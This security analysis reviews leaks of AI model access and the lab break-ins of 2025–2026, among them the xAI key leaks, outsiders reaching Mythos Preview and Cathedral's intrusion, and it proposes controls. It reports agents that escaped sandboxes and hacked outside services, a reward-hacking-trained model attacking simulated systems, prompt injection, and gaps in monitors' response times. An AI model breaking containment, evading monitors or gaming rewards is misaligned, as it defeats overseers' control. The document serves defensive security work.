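On 1 May 2025, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that a member of xAI's technical staff had exposed an API key in a GitHub repository. GitGuardian found that the key gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models. These included grok-2.5V, which appeared to be unreleased, and research-grok-2p5v-1018, which appeared to be a development version. Others were private models for particular purposes, such as tweet-rejector and grok-spacex-2024-11-04. GitGuardian's Eric Fourrier said some of the models seemed to have had extra training on data from SpaceX or Tesla.

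On 2 March, GitGuardian's automated system had warned only the employee who leaked the key. The warning apparently had no effect, and the key still worked 59 days later, on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly. It did so after Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys had publicised the leak on LinkedIn.

xAI told GitGuardian to report the problem through its bug bounty programme, a scheme for outsiders who find security flaws. A few hours later the repository disappeared from GitHub. It is unclear when xAI revoked the key, and the company did not answer a request for comment. KrebsOnSecurity reported no misuse, but only xAI's own request logs could show whether strangers had used the key during those two months.

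On 13 July, Marko Elez published a script containing a second xAI key, which gave access to at least 52 models, according to a follow-up article by KrebsOnSecurity (2025). Elez worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a US government cost-cutting office associated with Musk, and had access to several sensitive federal databases. The repository containing the script disappeared soon after Caturegli emailed him, but Caturegli said the key still worked when the article came out the next day.

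The July leak is weaker evidence about unreleased models. The newest model on the list, grok-4-0709, was created on 9 July, around the time xAI publicly launched Grok 4. The article doesn't identify any of the other 51 as unreleased.

It is also unclear how a government employee got the key. Elez had worked for several of Musk's companies before joining DOGE, so he may have kept it from an earlier job, in which case xAI should have cancelled it when he left. Or he may have been given it for his government work. In May, KrebsOnSecurity described the person behind the earlier leak as an xAI employee, but its July article described them as another DOGE worker.

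Both leaks were worse because one key gave access to so many models. A rough measure of exposure is the number of models multiplied by the number of days they were exposed. The first key exposed 60 models for at least 59 days, or at least 3,540 model-days. A key limited to the two models its owner needed, and valid for a week, would have exposed at most 14 model-days.

### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

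On 21 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and used the model regularly since. The story relied on one unnamed person and documents. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, so there is little doubt that it had access.

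The same unnamed person provided the details. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which reproduces an extract from the Bloomberg story, describes the forum as a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased models. They use bots to search GitHub and other unsecured sites for details that AI companies have left there. One member had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through a firm they had evaluated the models for.

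That permission apparently did not include Mythos Preview's online location. The group guessed it from the format Anthropic had used for other models, which it knew from data stolen from Mercor, the training-data startup breached through LiteLLM. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* attributes the LiteLLM compromise to a group called TeamPCP and says another group, Lapsus$, then used it to target Mercor and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. Mercor's breach therefore seems to have damaged Anthropic's security even though Mercor's attackers never entered Anthropic's network.

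Guessing a model's location should not be enough to gain access to it. If the reported account is right, the contractor's permission probably covered models in general, or at least more models than the work required. The person also claimed that the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models, which would fit that explanation, but Anthropic has not confirmed the claim.

Model names are often easy to guess. Four of the xAI names that KrebsOnSecurity published end in what looks like a date, so somebody who knows the rest of the name can try every date in a year with at most 366 attempts. Random names make guessing impractical, but staff and contractors still have to know them to use the models, so the gateway has to reject requests from people without permission even when they have the right name.

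In April Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", as quoted in Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The company had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own systems. That was reassuring about the weights, but less so about access to Mythos Preview, which the vendor's environment could evidently reach.

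In August, Anthropic described an incident in which labelling contractors obtained an API key. This is probably the same incident, since it also came to light in April and lasted roughly two weeks, but the accounts differ on the method. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says the group used a contractor's credentials, which suggests misuse of an existing account, while Anthropic described a key that the contractors should not have had. Both could be true if the contractor's account gave access to the key.

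Anthropic also said it contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. But on 23 April, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the group still had access, citing a two-day-old Bloomberg story. That claim may have been out of date.

The intrusion probably came to light because somebody talked to a reporter. In its April statement, Anthropic referred to "a report", and no account describes an earlier internal alarm. Google also discovered Ding's copying only after receiving outside information. Bloomberg's source said the group had avoided cybersecurity prompts and asked for harmless things such as simple websites so that Anthropic would not notice. This may be true, but anyone close to the group had a reason to make its conduct sound harmless.

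Anthropic had already revealed the model's existence through an unrelated mistake in March, when it misconfigured the content-management system behind its public website and left details of the model in a publicly accessible database. The company blamed human error, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic's Legal Wins, IPO, Next-Gen 'Mythos' Leap*. The mistake did not give anyone access to the model. The Discord group may have learned from it what to look for, but Anthropic itself published the model's name on the day the group got in.

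### What query access gives an intruder

Besides using the model, an intruder with access to an endpoint may see the list of available models, which reveals what the company is working on. A competitor could have learned from xAI's list that the company was developing Grok 2.5 and had built a model for SpaceX.

Models trained on private data can reveal some of that data. Caturegli warned that the private xAI models were likely trained on proprietary information and might expose details of internal work. He saw no sign that the key gave access to federal or user data. A model doesn't store documents in a searchable form, so an intruder would get fragments and could not easily tell the real ones from invented ones. A real fragment may still be useful to the intruder if it is a project name or a password.

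Querying a model does not normally reveal its weights, but in 2024 a team that included researchers from Google DeepMind recovered the entire final layer of two small, older OpenAI models through the API for less than $20. The method relied on the API returning detailed probabilities alongside the text, and OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. One layer is a small part of a model and cannot run on its own, but an internal endpoint that gives researchers these probabilities may expose more than the public service does.

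An endpoint becomes much more dangerous when the model behind it can act on other systems. A staff assistant may search internal documents, read private code or run programs. An intruder who obtains an employee's key for one may be able to ask it for a secret design document in plain English. GitGuardian told xAI that the leaked key could be used "with the identity of the user". If an API also lets that user download files, read stored conversations or start training jobs, the intruder may be able to as well. A company can prevent this by issuing keys that can only be used to send text to a model and requiring separate approval for everything else.

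GitGuardian's marketing chief, Carole Winqwist, also mentioned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will later read. An attacker with private access to a model can test many versions of the instructions until one works, then put it in a web page or document that the company's assistants are likely to open. Winqwist suggested that an attacker might also modify the model, but this would require permission to train it, and KrebsOnSecurity did not report that the xAI key gave that permission.

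An intruder could also use Mythos Preview's hacking ability to look for weaknesses in the company that made it. According to the unnamed person, the Discord group built websites with the model and did not use it this way, but a state-backed group with the same access would have little reason to show the same restraint.

David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random online forum had access, China had already breached the model. He offered no evidence, but the claim is plausible because intelligence services are good at recruiting people with access, and stolen Mercor data may have reached others. However, the group's method also required a contractor's permissions, which not every attacker has.

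### Company-wide or need-to-know use

AI companies publish little about which employees may use a new model or what checks come first. Anthropic wrote in its risk assessment for Mythos Preview that the model was "used heavily within Anthropic" for coding, generating data and other agentic tasks. This suggests that many staff had access, though a few teams could also account for the heavy use.

OpenAI's tenting in 2025 is the best-known example of need-to-know rules, but it mainly restricted who could see and discuss a project. A company can restrict knowledge of a training method while letting everyone use the resulting model, or let thousands of people query a model while only a few engineers can access its weights.

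The main argument for need-to-know access is that fewer keys mean fewer leaks. There is no good public figure for how often keys leak, but suppose each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking in a year. A company that issues 3,000 keys should then expect three leaks a year, while one that issues 150 should expect one about every seven years. Narrow access also makes a leak easier to investigate, since there are fewer people to check.

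Company-wide use has benefits, however. Staff in many jobs find faults that a small test team would miss. Safety researchers outside the project can examine the model before release, which matters because the people who built it are under the most pressure to ship it. Wide access also removes a reason for staff to share keys. Those without access to the best model may borrow a colleague's key, which makes the company's usage records inaccurate.

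The known intrusion reportedly ran through an evaluation contractor, so the Mythos case does not show that ordinary employees are the weak point. Anthropic's staff had an early version for six weeks before the announcement, and nobody has reported a leak of access through them in that period. Lindner blamed the number of partners, estimating that thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access, which he said made a leak nearly inevitable. His estimate may be about right, but the reported route did not involve any of those partners.

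A company can set different access rules for different models. It could let all staff use an ordinary pre-release version through a chat page, which needs no keys on laptops, and limit API access to those who ask for it. Need-to-know access better suits models without safeguards and models trained to find the limit of a dangerous skill, because few people have a reason to use them and an outsider with a key could do much more harm.

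### Controls on keys and accounts

Device-bound keys would probably have made the xAI leaks harmless. A security chip in the employee's laptop creates a secret that never leaves the chip. At each login, the server sends a fresh random number, the chip signs it, and the server checks the signature before issuing a pass that works only from that machine. A key copied from GitHub would therefore not work on another computer. Automated jobs are harder to protect this way because they run on whichever cluster machine is free, so the company has to tie the key to the job instead.

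Binding keys to approved devices would have been less effective against a contractor who was willing to help. Other members of the Discord group could not have used a copied key, but the contractor could have forwarded their requests from an approved laptop. Anthropic allows only devices it manages to log in to systems that contain weights, but a contractor can send text to an endpoint without logging in to those systems.

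Keys that expire limit the damage from a leak that nobody notices. If a key lasts 90 days and leaks at a random moment, it will work for another 45 days on average. With an eight-hour key, the average is four hours. Staff can get a new key automatically when they log in each morning. Expiry would not have stopped a contractor whose account was still active. It might have stopped one whose work had ended, but the reports don't settle which was the case. *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, recommends managing API keys, web addresses and contractor departures as strictly as the systems that control logins to production.

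A company should also receive warnings about its own leaked keys. If it has registered the format of its keys with GitHub, GitHub can report matches it finds in public code. The company can then revoke a leaked key within minutes, without waiting for the employee to read an email. This would have helped xAI in both cases.

Logs need to identify individuals. If a labelling firm's 50 workers share one account, the AI company can see that the firm used a model but not which worker did. Summer Fowler, who teaches for IANS, wants logs that show "not just who got in, but what model they touched and why". Recording the reason matters because the Discord group's prompts looked ordinary, so software that searched them for hacking attempts would presumably have found nothing.

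The choice of model would have been a much better warning sign. If a contractor's assignment covers two models, any request for a third is suspicious, whatever its content. Honest contractors rarely have a reason to try another model's name, so this check avoids most of the false alarms that make it hard to detect theft from unusual behaviour. The company can block the request and alert somebody at the same time. It can also register a few plausible names for models that do not exist and investigate anyone who requests them.

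Rate limits restrict how much model output an intruder can collect. If a company allows each person 200,000 tokens of output a day, one intruder could collect 2.8 million tokens, or about two million words, in two weeks. A stolen key for an automated job that produces 1,000 tokens a second could yield 1.2 billion tokens in the same time, which would be far more useful for training an imitation. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data would do little to prevent this, because 1.2 billion tokens of text take up only about five gigabytes. Rate limits would not have stopped the Discord group from building its websites, though. Staff who run large tests also need exemptions from them.

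### Separating contractors from unreleased models

The strongest protection against the kind of access reported in April is to give contractors their own gateway, connected only to the models in their assignment. A contractor who guesses another model's name still can't reach it, because the gateway has no route to it. This is safer than a shared gateway with a list of permissions, where one wrong setting can expose every model behind it.

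The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million contractor exchanges over eleven months, or roughly 400,000 a day, with its bioweapon filters switched off. An intruder who steals a contractor account may therefore get a model that is less restricted than the public one, as well as newer. A company that needs filters off for some of this work can switch them off only for the tasks and people that require it.

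Separation would probably not be prohibitively expensive. If people typed all of those exchanges at 200 a day each, the work would take about 2,000 people. Giving each of them a $1,000 managed laptop would cost $2 million, before support and shipping. But many labelling firms hire freelancers for short jobs, so the company would constantly be sending out and recovering laptops. A remote desktop running in the company's own data centre is cheaper to withdraw, although a contractor can still let somebody else use it.

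Outside evaluators are harder to confine. Testing for dangerous abilities may require a model without safeguards, detailed probabilities, high rate limits and tools for running code, all of which would make a stolen account more damaging. Removing them would protect the model better but weaken the test. A company can instead limit access to named individuals, bind their keys to specific machines and end the access when the evaluation ends. Evaluators may reasonably object to the company logging every prompt, because the logs reveal what they are looking for. The company could keep their full prompts with a separate security team, where the model's developers cannot read them, and still record who used which model and when.

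## Outside researchers inside Anthropic's business systems, October 2026

Like most large companies, AI companies run sales, recruitment and staff chat on software from other firms. In October 2026 Cathedral, a new cybersecurity startup, showed that it could get into Anthropic through these systems. It is easy to treat them as less important than the research clusters because companies have no reason to keep model weights in them. Cathedral's founders are former DOGE staff, including Marko Elez, who had published the second xAI key a year earlier.

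### How Cathedral got in

Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Anthropic says Cathedral's researchers first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. They then turned to flaws in the third-party business software that Anthropic uses. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Cathedral's AI agents found paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages in less than 12 hours. Yildirim's account draws on the Washington Post, which reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report. Some of the messages discussed advanced AI models, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*.

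The 12-hour figure comes from Cathedral and excludes the days of failed attempts. Cathedral also seems to have moved to an easier target at the same time as it switched from human researchers to AI agents, a switch reported in TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. It is therefore hard to tell how much the agents contributed. TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* reports that some outside researchers attributed the break-in to the target's lapse in basic security hygiene around third-party software.

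Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral reached a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems and data in them, including business contacts at customers and partners and some basic account records. It said the researchers did not reach source code, model weights or Claude users' conversations. This is Anthropic's own account, but the press reports don't mention Cathedral claiming access to any of the three.

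It is less clear whether Cathedral read any Slack messages. Anthropic's confirmed list, as reported, does not mention them, and Cathedral could have found a way to reach the messages without reading them. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice, according to Inc. Russia. It may have opened only enough messages to prove that it had access.

Cathedral reported its findings in early October and told the makers of the affected software, whose names remain secret for security reasons. Anthropic switched off the affected services until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. It found no sign that anyone else had exploited the flaws, and it informed federal officials.

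### The dispute over how serious it was

Cathedral wrote that weaknesses in ordinary business software can compromise even the most advanced organisations. An unnamed senior Trump administration official told the Post that if "a bunch of kids" with a new company could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. The official compared the importance of Anthropic's technology to that of nuclear weapons.

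Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the consequences for national security. The evidence supports Anthropic on model weights, because nothing published suggests that Cathedral got near them. Anthropic's argument is weaker for algorithmic secrets, because staff can explain a method in a chat message or a meeting, and a reader who understands it doesn't need the source code. How much damage a spy could have done depends on what staff wrote in the accessible messages, which neither side has published.

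Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI startup Cognition, studied the findings and called them serious. He thought they showed a gap in how Anthropic deals with outside software suppliers and that Anthropic could have done better, but said the whole industry struggles with this.

Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. This is better than in the Ding and Mythos Preview cases, where the companies apparently learned of the problem from outsiders. But "some" leaves open how much the monitoring missed. Cathedral's agents also worked fast, while a spy could spread the same steps over several months.

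The complaint about the programme's rules is that Cathedral did not disclose everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral's answer that its access was minimal does not address this, because a tester can open very few files and still leave some out of the report. Without a full list, the company cannot tell the tester's traces from those of a real intruder who used the same flaw.

Both sides have money at stake. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the military and government bodies. It has raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion, and three federal agencies recently hired it. A widely reported break-in at a leading AI company is good advertising for it. On 2 November, a week after the story appeared, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced that Cathedral's researchers would use OpenAI's models to test OpenAI's defences. Gavin Kliger, Cathedral's chief executive, was previously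 the Pentagon's chief data officer and reportedly had a part in the Pentagon's public dispute with Anthropic. The administration works with Cathedral on scenarios for AI-related attacks, so the official who praised its speed was not neutral either.

Anthropic had reason to play the incident down because the story came out hours after the company first filed to sell shares to the public. Each side has an interest in the story, but they mostly agree on the basic facts.

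### How a sales tool can open other systems

Nobody has published the flaws that Cathedral used, so the following describes how such break-ins usually work and may differ from what happened at Anthropic.

Business programs are more useful when they are connected. A sales tool, for example, may post updates in staff chat, read calendars and save meeting transcripts. An administrator approves the connection once, and the chat system gives the sales tool a token, which the tool's supplier stores on its own servers. The tool can then fetch whatever the token allows at any time, without anyone logging in.

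Anthropic's staff log in with physical keys, but these don't protect the tool's token, because a program can't touch a key. Someone who finds a flaw in the tool can use its token and look like the tool. The token is a form of standing privilege, and many companies grant more access than the tool needs because broad permissions are quicker to set up.

In August 2025 attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, a sales chat product, and used them to copy records from hundreds of companies that had connected Drift to Salesforce, a customer database. Cloudflare, one of those companies, searched the stolen records and found 104 of its own API tokens, which give access to technical systems. Many of them had presumably arrived in customers' support requests.

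Data from Armadin, a startup that sells simulated attacks, suggests that this is common. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Armadin Tests Find 88% of Severe Flaws Outside Vendor Advisories*, just under half of Armadin's simulated attacks that began without a login relied on an exposed credential. Of those credentials, 71% belonged to applications or automated accounts and the rest to people. Armadin didn't disclose how many clients it had tested, and it benefits from alarming results.

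### What stands between staff chat and model weights

Anthropic uses segmentation, which means dividing a company's systems into zones and controlling every crossing between them, to keep its office systems apart from the machines that hold model weights. It also segments its tests of models' hacking skills, which it says run on dedicated infrastructure with no access to sensitive internal systems or customer data. The separation protected Anthropic, but models in some of those tests got onto the internet and broke into outside organisations.

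Going by Anthropic's published controls, an intruder who can read its staff chat and wants the model weights would still need a physical key, a managed laptop on an approved network, a colleague's approval and a way past the cap on outgoing data. Chat access provides none of these directly, but the messages can help the intruder with each of them.

| What staff write in chat | How it helps the intruder | What still stands in his way |
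| --- | --- | --- |
| Names and roles | Shows who can request weights and who approves | Physical keys, though these don't stop a bribed employee |
| Locations of models and storage | Saves him a search that might set off alarms | Permission checks on every request |
| Passwords and keys | May work immediately | Expiry, and rules that tie keys to a device or network |
| Plans and deadlines | Supplies a believable reason for a request | An approver who checks with the requester in person |

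The outsiders who guessed Mythos Preview's location had help of this kind from stolen contractor data.

Pasted credentials are the most dangerous item in the table. Suppose 3,000 employees each write 40 messages a day on 250 days a year, or 30 million messages in total. If one message in a million contains a working key, staff post 30 keys a year. If each key works for 90 days after posting, an intruder who gets in on a random day will find about seven that still work. If keys expire after eight hours, the intruder will find a working one only about one time in 37. These figures are invented, but the ratio between the two results depends only on how long the keys last. Software can search all 30 million messages in minutes for anything shaped like a key.

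AI assistants in workplace chat can give an intruder a shorter route to a company's code. Tenable, a security company, described how Claude Tag, an assistant that Anthropic released for Slack in June 2026, can read a connected code repository and answer any member of a shared channel. An intruder who can post in such a channel, not just read it, could ask for code that he has no permission to open himself. The administrator decides which repositories to connect, and how Anthropic configures the assistant in its own Slack is not public.

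Segmentation also has to cover systems that serve every zone, such as backups, the software that manages laptops, and the service that checks logins. In one of Armadin's tests, the attackers started from an ordinary account, used a flaw in backup software to read the credentials it held, and obtained password data for the administrators of the whole network. An employee's laptop also connects zones if she uses it for both office chat and the research cluster. The locked-down laptops that Volkov and colleagues proposed would remove that connection, but she would need two machines.

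We cannot tell from this whether the barriers at Anthropic would have held. Cathedral had reason to stop once it had something to report, and there is no public evidence that it tried to enter research systems.

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In July 2024, The New York Times reported an earlier intrusion at OpenAI. A hacker had got into the company's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The newspaper's two unnamed sources said he did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

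OpenAI told its staff about the hack in April 2023 and also informed its board, but it did not tell the public. Its executives reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information, and they believed he was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. They did not inform the FBI. Anthropic did tell federal officials about Cathedral. The public learned of that case within about three weeks, compared with fifteen months for the OpenAI hack, and in both cases the news came from a newspaper.

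The 2023 OpenAI intruder was a real thief, so that case is better evidence of what an attacker can gain from chat access. He got technical details and, as far as anyone has reported, went no further. OpenAI based its decision about whether to tell the public on whether customer data was involved, which undervalues research discussions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, argued in a memo to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the incident before he joined.

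Other people may want the same conversations badly enough to take much greater risks. Yildirim reports that a former OpenAI engineer is accused of secretly planting a recording device in a restricted conference room, and that the FBI is exploring whether he meant to offer information to the Saudi government. If the allegation is true, he took a serious personal risk to get the kind of recordings that an intruder in a company's meeting software could download from abroad.

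### Protecting what staff write

A company can start by listing every outside program connected to its chat, mail and files, removing those that nobody uses, and limiting the rest to the access they need. This barely affects researchers, because most of these programs serve sales and administration. Suppliers still have to fix flaws in their programs, but a flaw in a program that can only post messages does not expose any messages.

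OpenAI's tenting keeps uncleared employees out of a project's discussions. But backup and legal records tools usually need access to every channel, including private ones, so an intruder who takes over one of these tools can read them all.

Deleting old messages is a simple way to limit what an intruder can steal. If a company has kept a year of messages and starts deleting them after 90 days, an intruder finds about a quarter as many. But researchers would lose the record of why they abandoned an idea eight months ago unless they had written it down somewhere safer, and lawyers may require the company to keep some messages.

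A stricter company can move discussion of unreleased models to a chat system inside the research zone, with no outside programs connected. RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили защиту за 12 часов* reports that in September a developer who publicly resigned from Anthropic criticised it for relying on ordinary messengers such as Slack to discuss critical work. A separate system would address that criticism, but staff could not read it on their phones or connect their usual tools to it. Some would go back to the ordinary chat when in a hurry, so the company would still have to search it for keys and project names.

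OpenAI appears to see the connections between its systems and outside services as a weak point. On 6 November it announced that Hacktron, whose researchers had taken over employees' ChatGPT accounts in July, would test those connections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026).

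## AI agents in research clusters: OpenAI's changes after July 2026

AI companies run large numbers of agents inside their own research clusters, where the agents already have access, unlike Cathedral's AI agents, which attacked Anthropic from outside. An agent is a program in which a model works through a task step by step, running commands and reading the results with little human help. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

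OpenAI reports that its median researcher, ranked by agent use, used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of model time a day at public API prices, and the 90th percentile user more than $7,000.

### What changes when agents do the engineering

Agents run a lot of code and install software packages as they write scripts, run them, read the errors and try again. An engineer can read most of the code she runs herself, but not the code that ten agents run at the same time. A malicious package therefore gets more chances to run, and fewer people look at it first. Waiting periods and internal mirrors protect agents as well as they protect researchers, if the agents can't switch them off.

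Agents also need credentials. An easy option is to let an agent use an engineer's login, but the agent can then reach everything she can, and their actions look alike in the logs. Requiring a physical security key doesn't limit the agent much, because the agent can keep working after she has touched the key and logged in. It is safer to give each agent its own identity with access only to what its task needs, but someone then has to work out what access thousands of tasks need.

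Prompt injection also becomes a bigger problem, because agents read web pages, documentation and other people's code, any of which can contain hidden instructions. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, combined a hijacking attack with two software flaws in a 2025 test against ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on its user's behalf. The attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. A coding agent in a research cluster may hold much more valuable logins.

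Newer models are harder to hijack. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026, is significantly more robust to prompt injection than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But the number of agents matters as well. Suppose 30,000 agents each read 100 outside documents a day, and one document in a million contains hostile instructions. The agents will then read three hostile documents a day. If 1% of these succeed, an attacker takes over an agent about once a month. A model that is ten times more robust reduces this to about once a year, and ten times as many agents would bring it back to once a month. (Apart from the 30,000, these figures are invented.)

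An agent can also misuse its access without any outside attacker. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the trained model was inclined to break out of its sandbox and attack simulated internal systems. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic's real training also included flawed environments, although the company tries to remove them.

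In some ways agents are easier to control than employees. They can't carry a storage drive out of the building or photograph a screen, and a company can record everything they read and do with much less intrusion on privacy. It can also check each action before it happens, as Anthropic does on its main platform. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or nearly 700 a day.

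A separate system at Anthropic reviews the agents' activity afterwards. Each week it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts for more automated review and passes about 50 to people, so the quality of the review depends almost entirely on the automated reviewers.

### July 2026 and the first response

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and of four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI (2026) said the unreleased model involved was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. The company said it had since deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

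OpenAI described its wider response on 18 August. Immediately after the incident, it had paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a job could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed the paused workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

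Astra's hacking ability was the other reason for the changes. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met that level. This means the model, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An agent with this ability is harder to contain, and its weights are more valuable to a thief.

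### The new requirements

OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes both for untrusted code and for software that a model's output could compromise. Even a program that only reads the output, for instance to score it, may have a flaw that unusual text can trigger.

OpenAI also put more controls between risky workloads and the internet. It designed them so that an attacker can't reach the internet or other internal networks by compromising only one workload or one service that supports it. The 2024 design already blocked outbound connections except to listed destinations, but that single rule fails if a listed destination has a flaw.

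OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Many jobs send requests to the same shared service, so whoever takes it over may be able to move from one job to others. The service may also have network permissions that the jobs lack. An internal package mirror is a shared service too, so a company that sets one up to keep out malicious packages has to protect it as carefully as the jobs that use it.

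OpenAI also reduced standing privileges and is investing in automated tests in which its own models continuously attack the cluster's boundaries. It applies the strictest version of all these rules to work involving Astra or hacking skills.

OpenAI introduced these measures mainly to contain models, but many of them also make it harder for people to steal weights. The table's judgements are inferences from how the measures work. The last row comes from Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), which lists encryption of checkpoints (saved snapshots of a model) among the restrictions for Astra.

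| Measure | Against an agent that misbehaves | Against a person who wants the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger sandboxes | Keep its code away from the machine and other jobs | Help against malicious packages, not against a researcher with approved access |
| Network isolation | Removes ways out | Slows or stops anyone who needs to send data out through the cluster's network |
| Fewer shared services | Leaves fewer ways to other jobs | Same benefit against an intruder in the cluster |
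| Fewer standing privileges | Leave less access to misuse | Strong protection against stolen accounts |
| Continuous testing | Finds flaws before an agent uses them | Finds flaws that an intruder could also use |
| Monitoring of models | Detects the behaviour directly | Little help, unless the thief works through an agent |
| Encrypted checkpoints | Make copied files useless without the key | Same benefit, until a job decrypts the weights to use them |

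Encryption is the measure most directly aimed at theft. If every copy of the weights is encrypted, including forgotten snapshots, a thief also needs the key. The company can also make an old copy unreadable by destroying its key. But a job has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model, so an intruder who controls the job may not need the key.

Of these changes, monitoring does the least to protect model weights. OpenAI's detectors inspect a model's activations for every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. The investigators check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft and similar behaviour. A person who copies the weights without using a model produces no tokens, so this system would not detect the theft.

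OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system flags a problem. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An hour is a quick response for a human organisation, but an agent can do a lot in that time. At one gigabit a second, an agent with an open route out of the network could send 450 gigabytes, and an agent that acts every five seconds could take 720 actions. This kind of monitoring works best as a backup to network isolation.

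Carlucci and colleagues had already questioned whether a 30-minute delay was short enough, given how fast agents act. They also found that the published policies they studied named nobody with the authority to pause or restrict a model's internal use. OpenAI's rule partly addresses this by naming the teams, but the research team may be reluctant to stop its own experiment.

### What it cost, and what resumed

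OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had taken substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar amount. Its most specific figure is for monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors, though this varies a lot between workloads. At that rate, if inference makes up 60% of a training run's computing, monitoring adds 12% to the total, and a 30-day run takes nearly 34 days on the same machines.

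Much of the delay came from stopping work. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. The table lists the other stoppages, including a second pause in September.

| Work at OpenAI | What stopped it | When it resumed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool-using inference in research clusters | The July incident | One workload at a time |
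| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two-week pause after the July incident | By 18 August, at a smaller scale |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Held until new requirements were in place | 28 August |
| Astra training and evaluations | Move to more secure environments | Some by 18 August, with a significant number still paused |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Temporary hold | Still on hold on 1 September |
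| Reinforcement learning and internal inference on frontier models | Model reached the internet on 20 September | 1 October |

The last row comes from OpenAI's statement of 23 October, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). The other rows come from the 18 August post and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Forkast quoted Mia Glaese, who leads safety and alignment work at OpenAI, as saying in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the secure environments first, so that research probably lost less time than other work.

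Outside experts estimated that the computing power used to investigate the July break-in cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to Forlini. That is a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size, and the delays probably cost it more. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically, so the whole cost should not be attributed to that incident. Astra's abilities would have required some of the safeguards anyway.

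### Training without the live internet

Despite the August changes, on 20 September a model in training exploited a configuration error and got limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to be closed. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and, during the pause, used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences.

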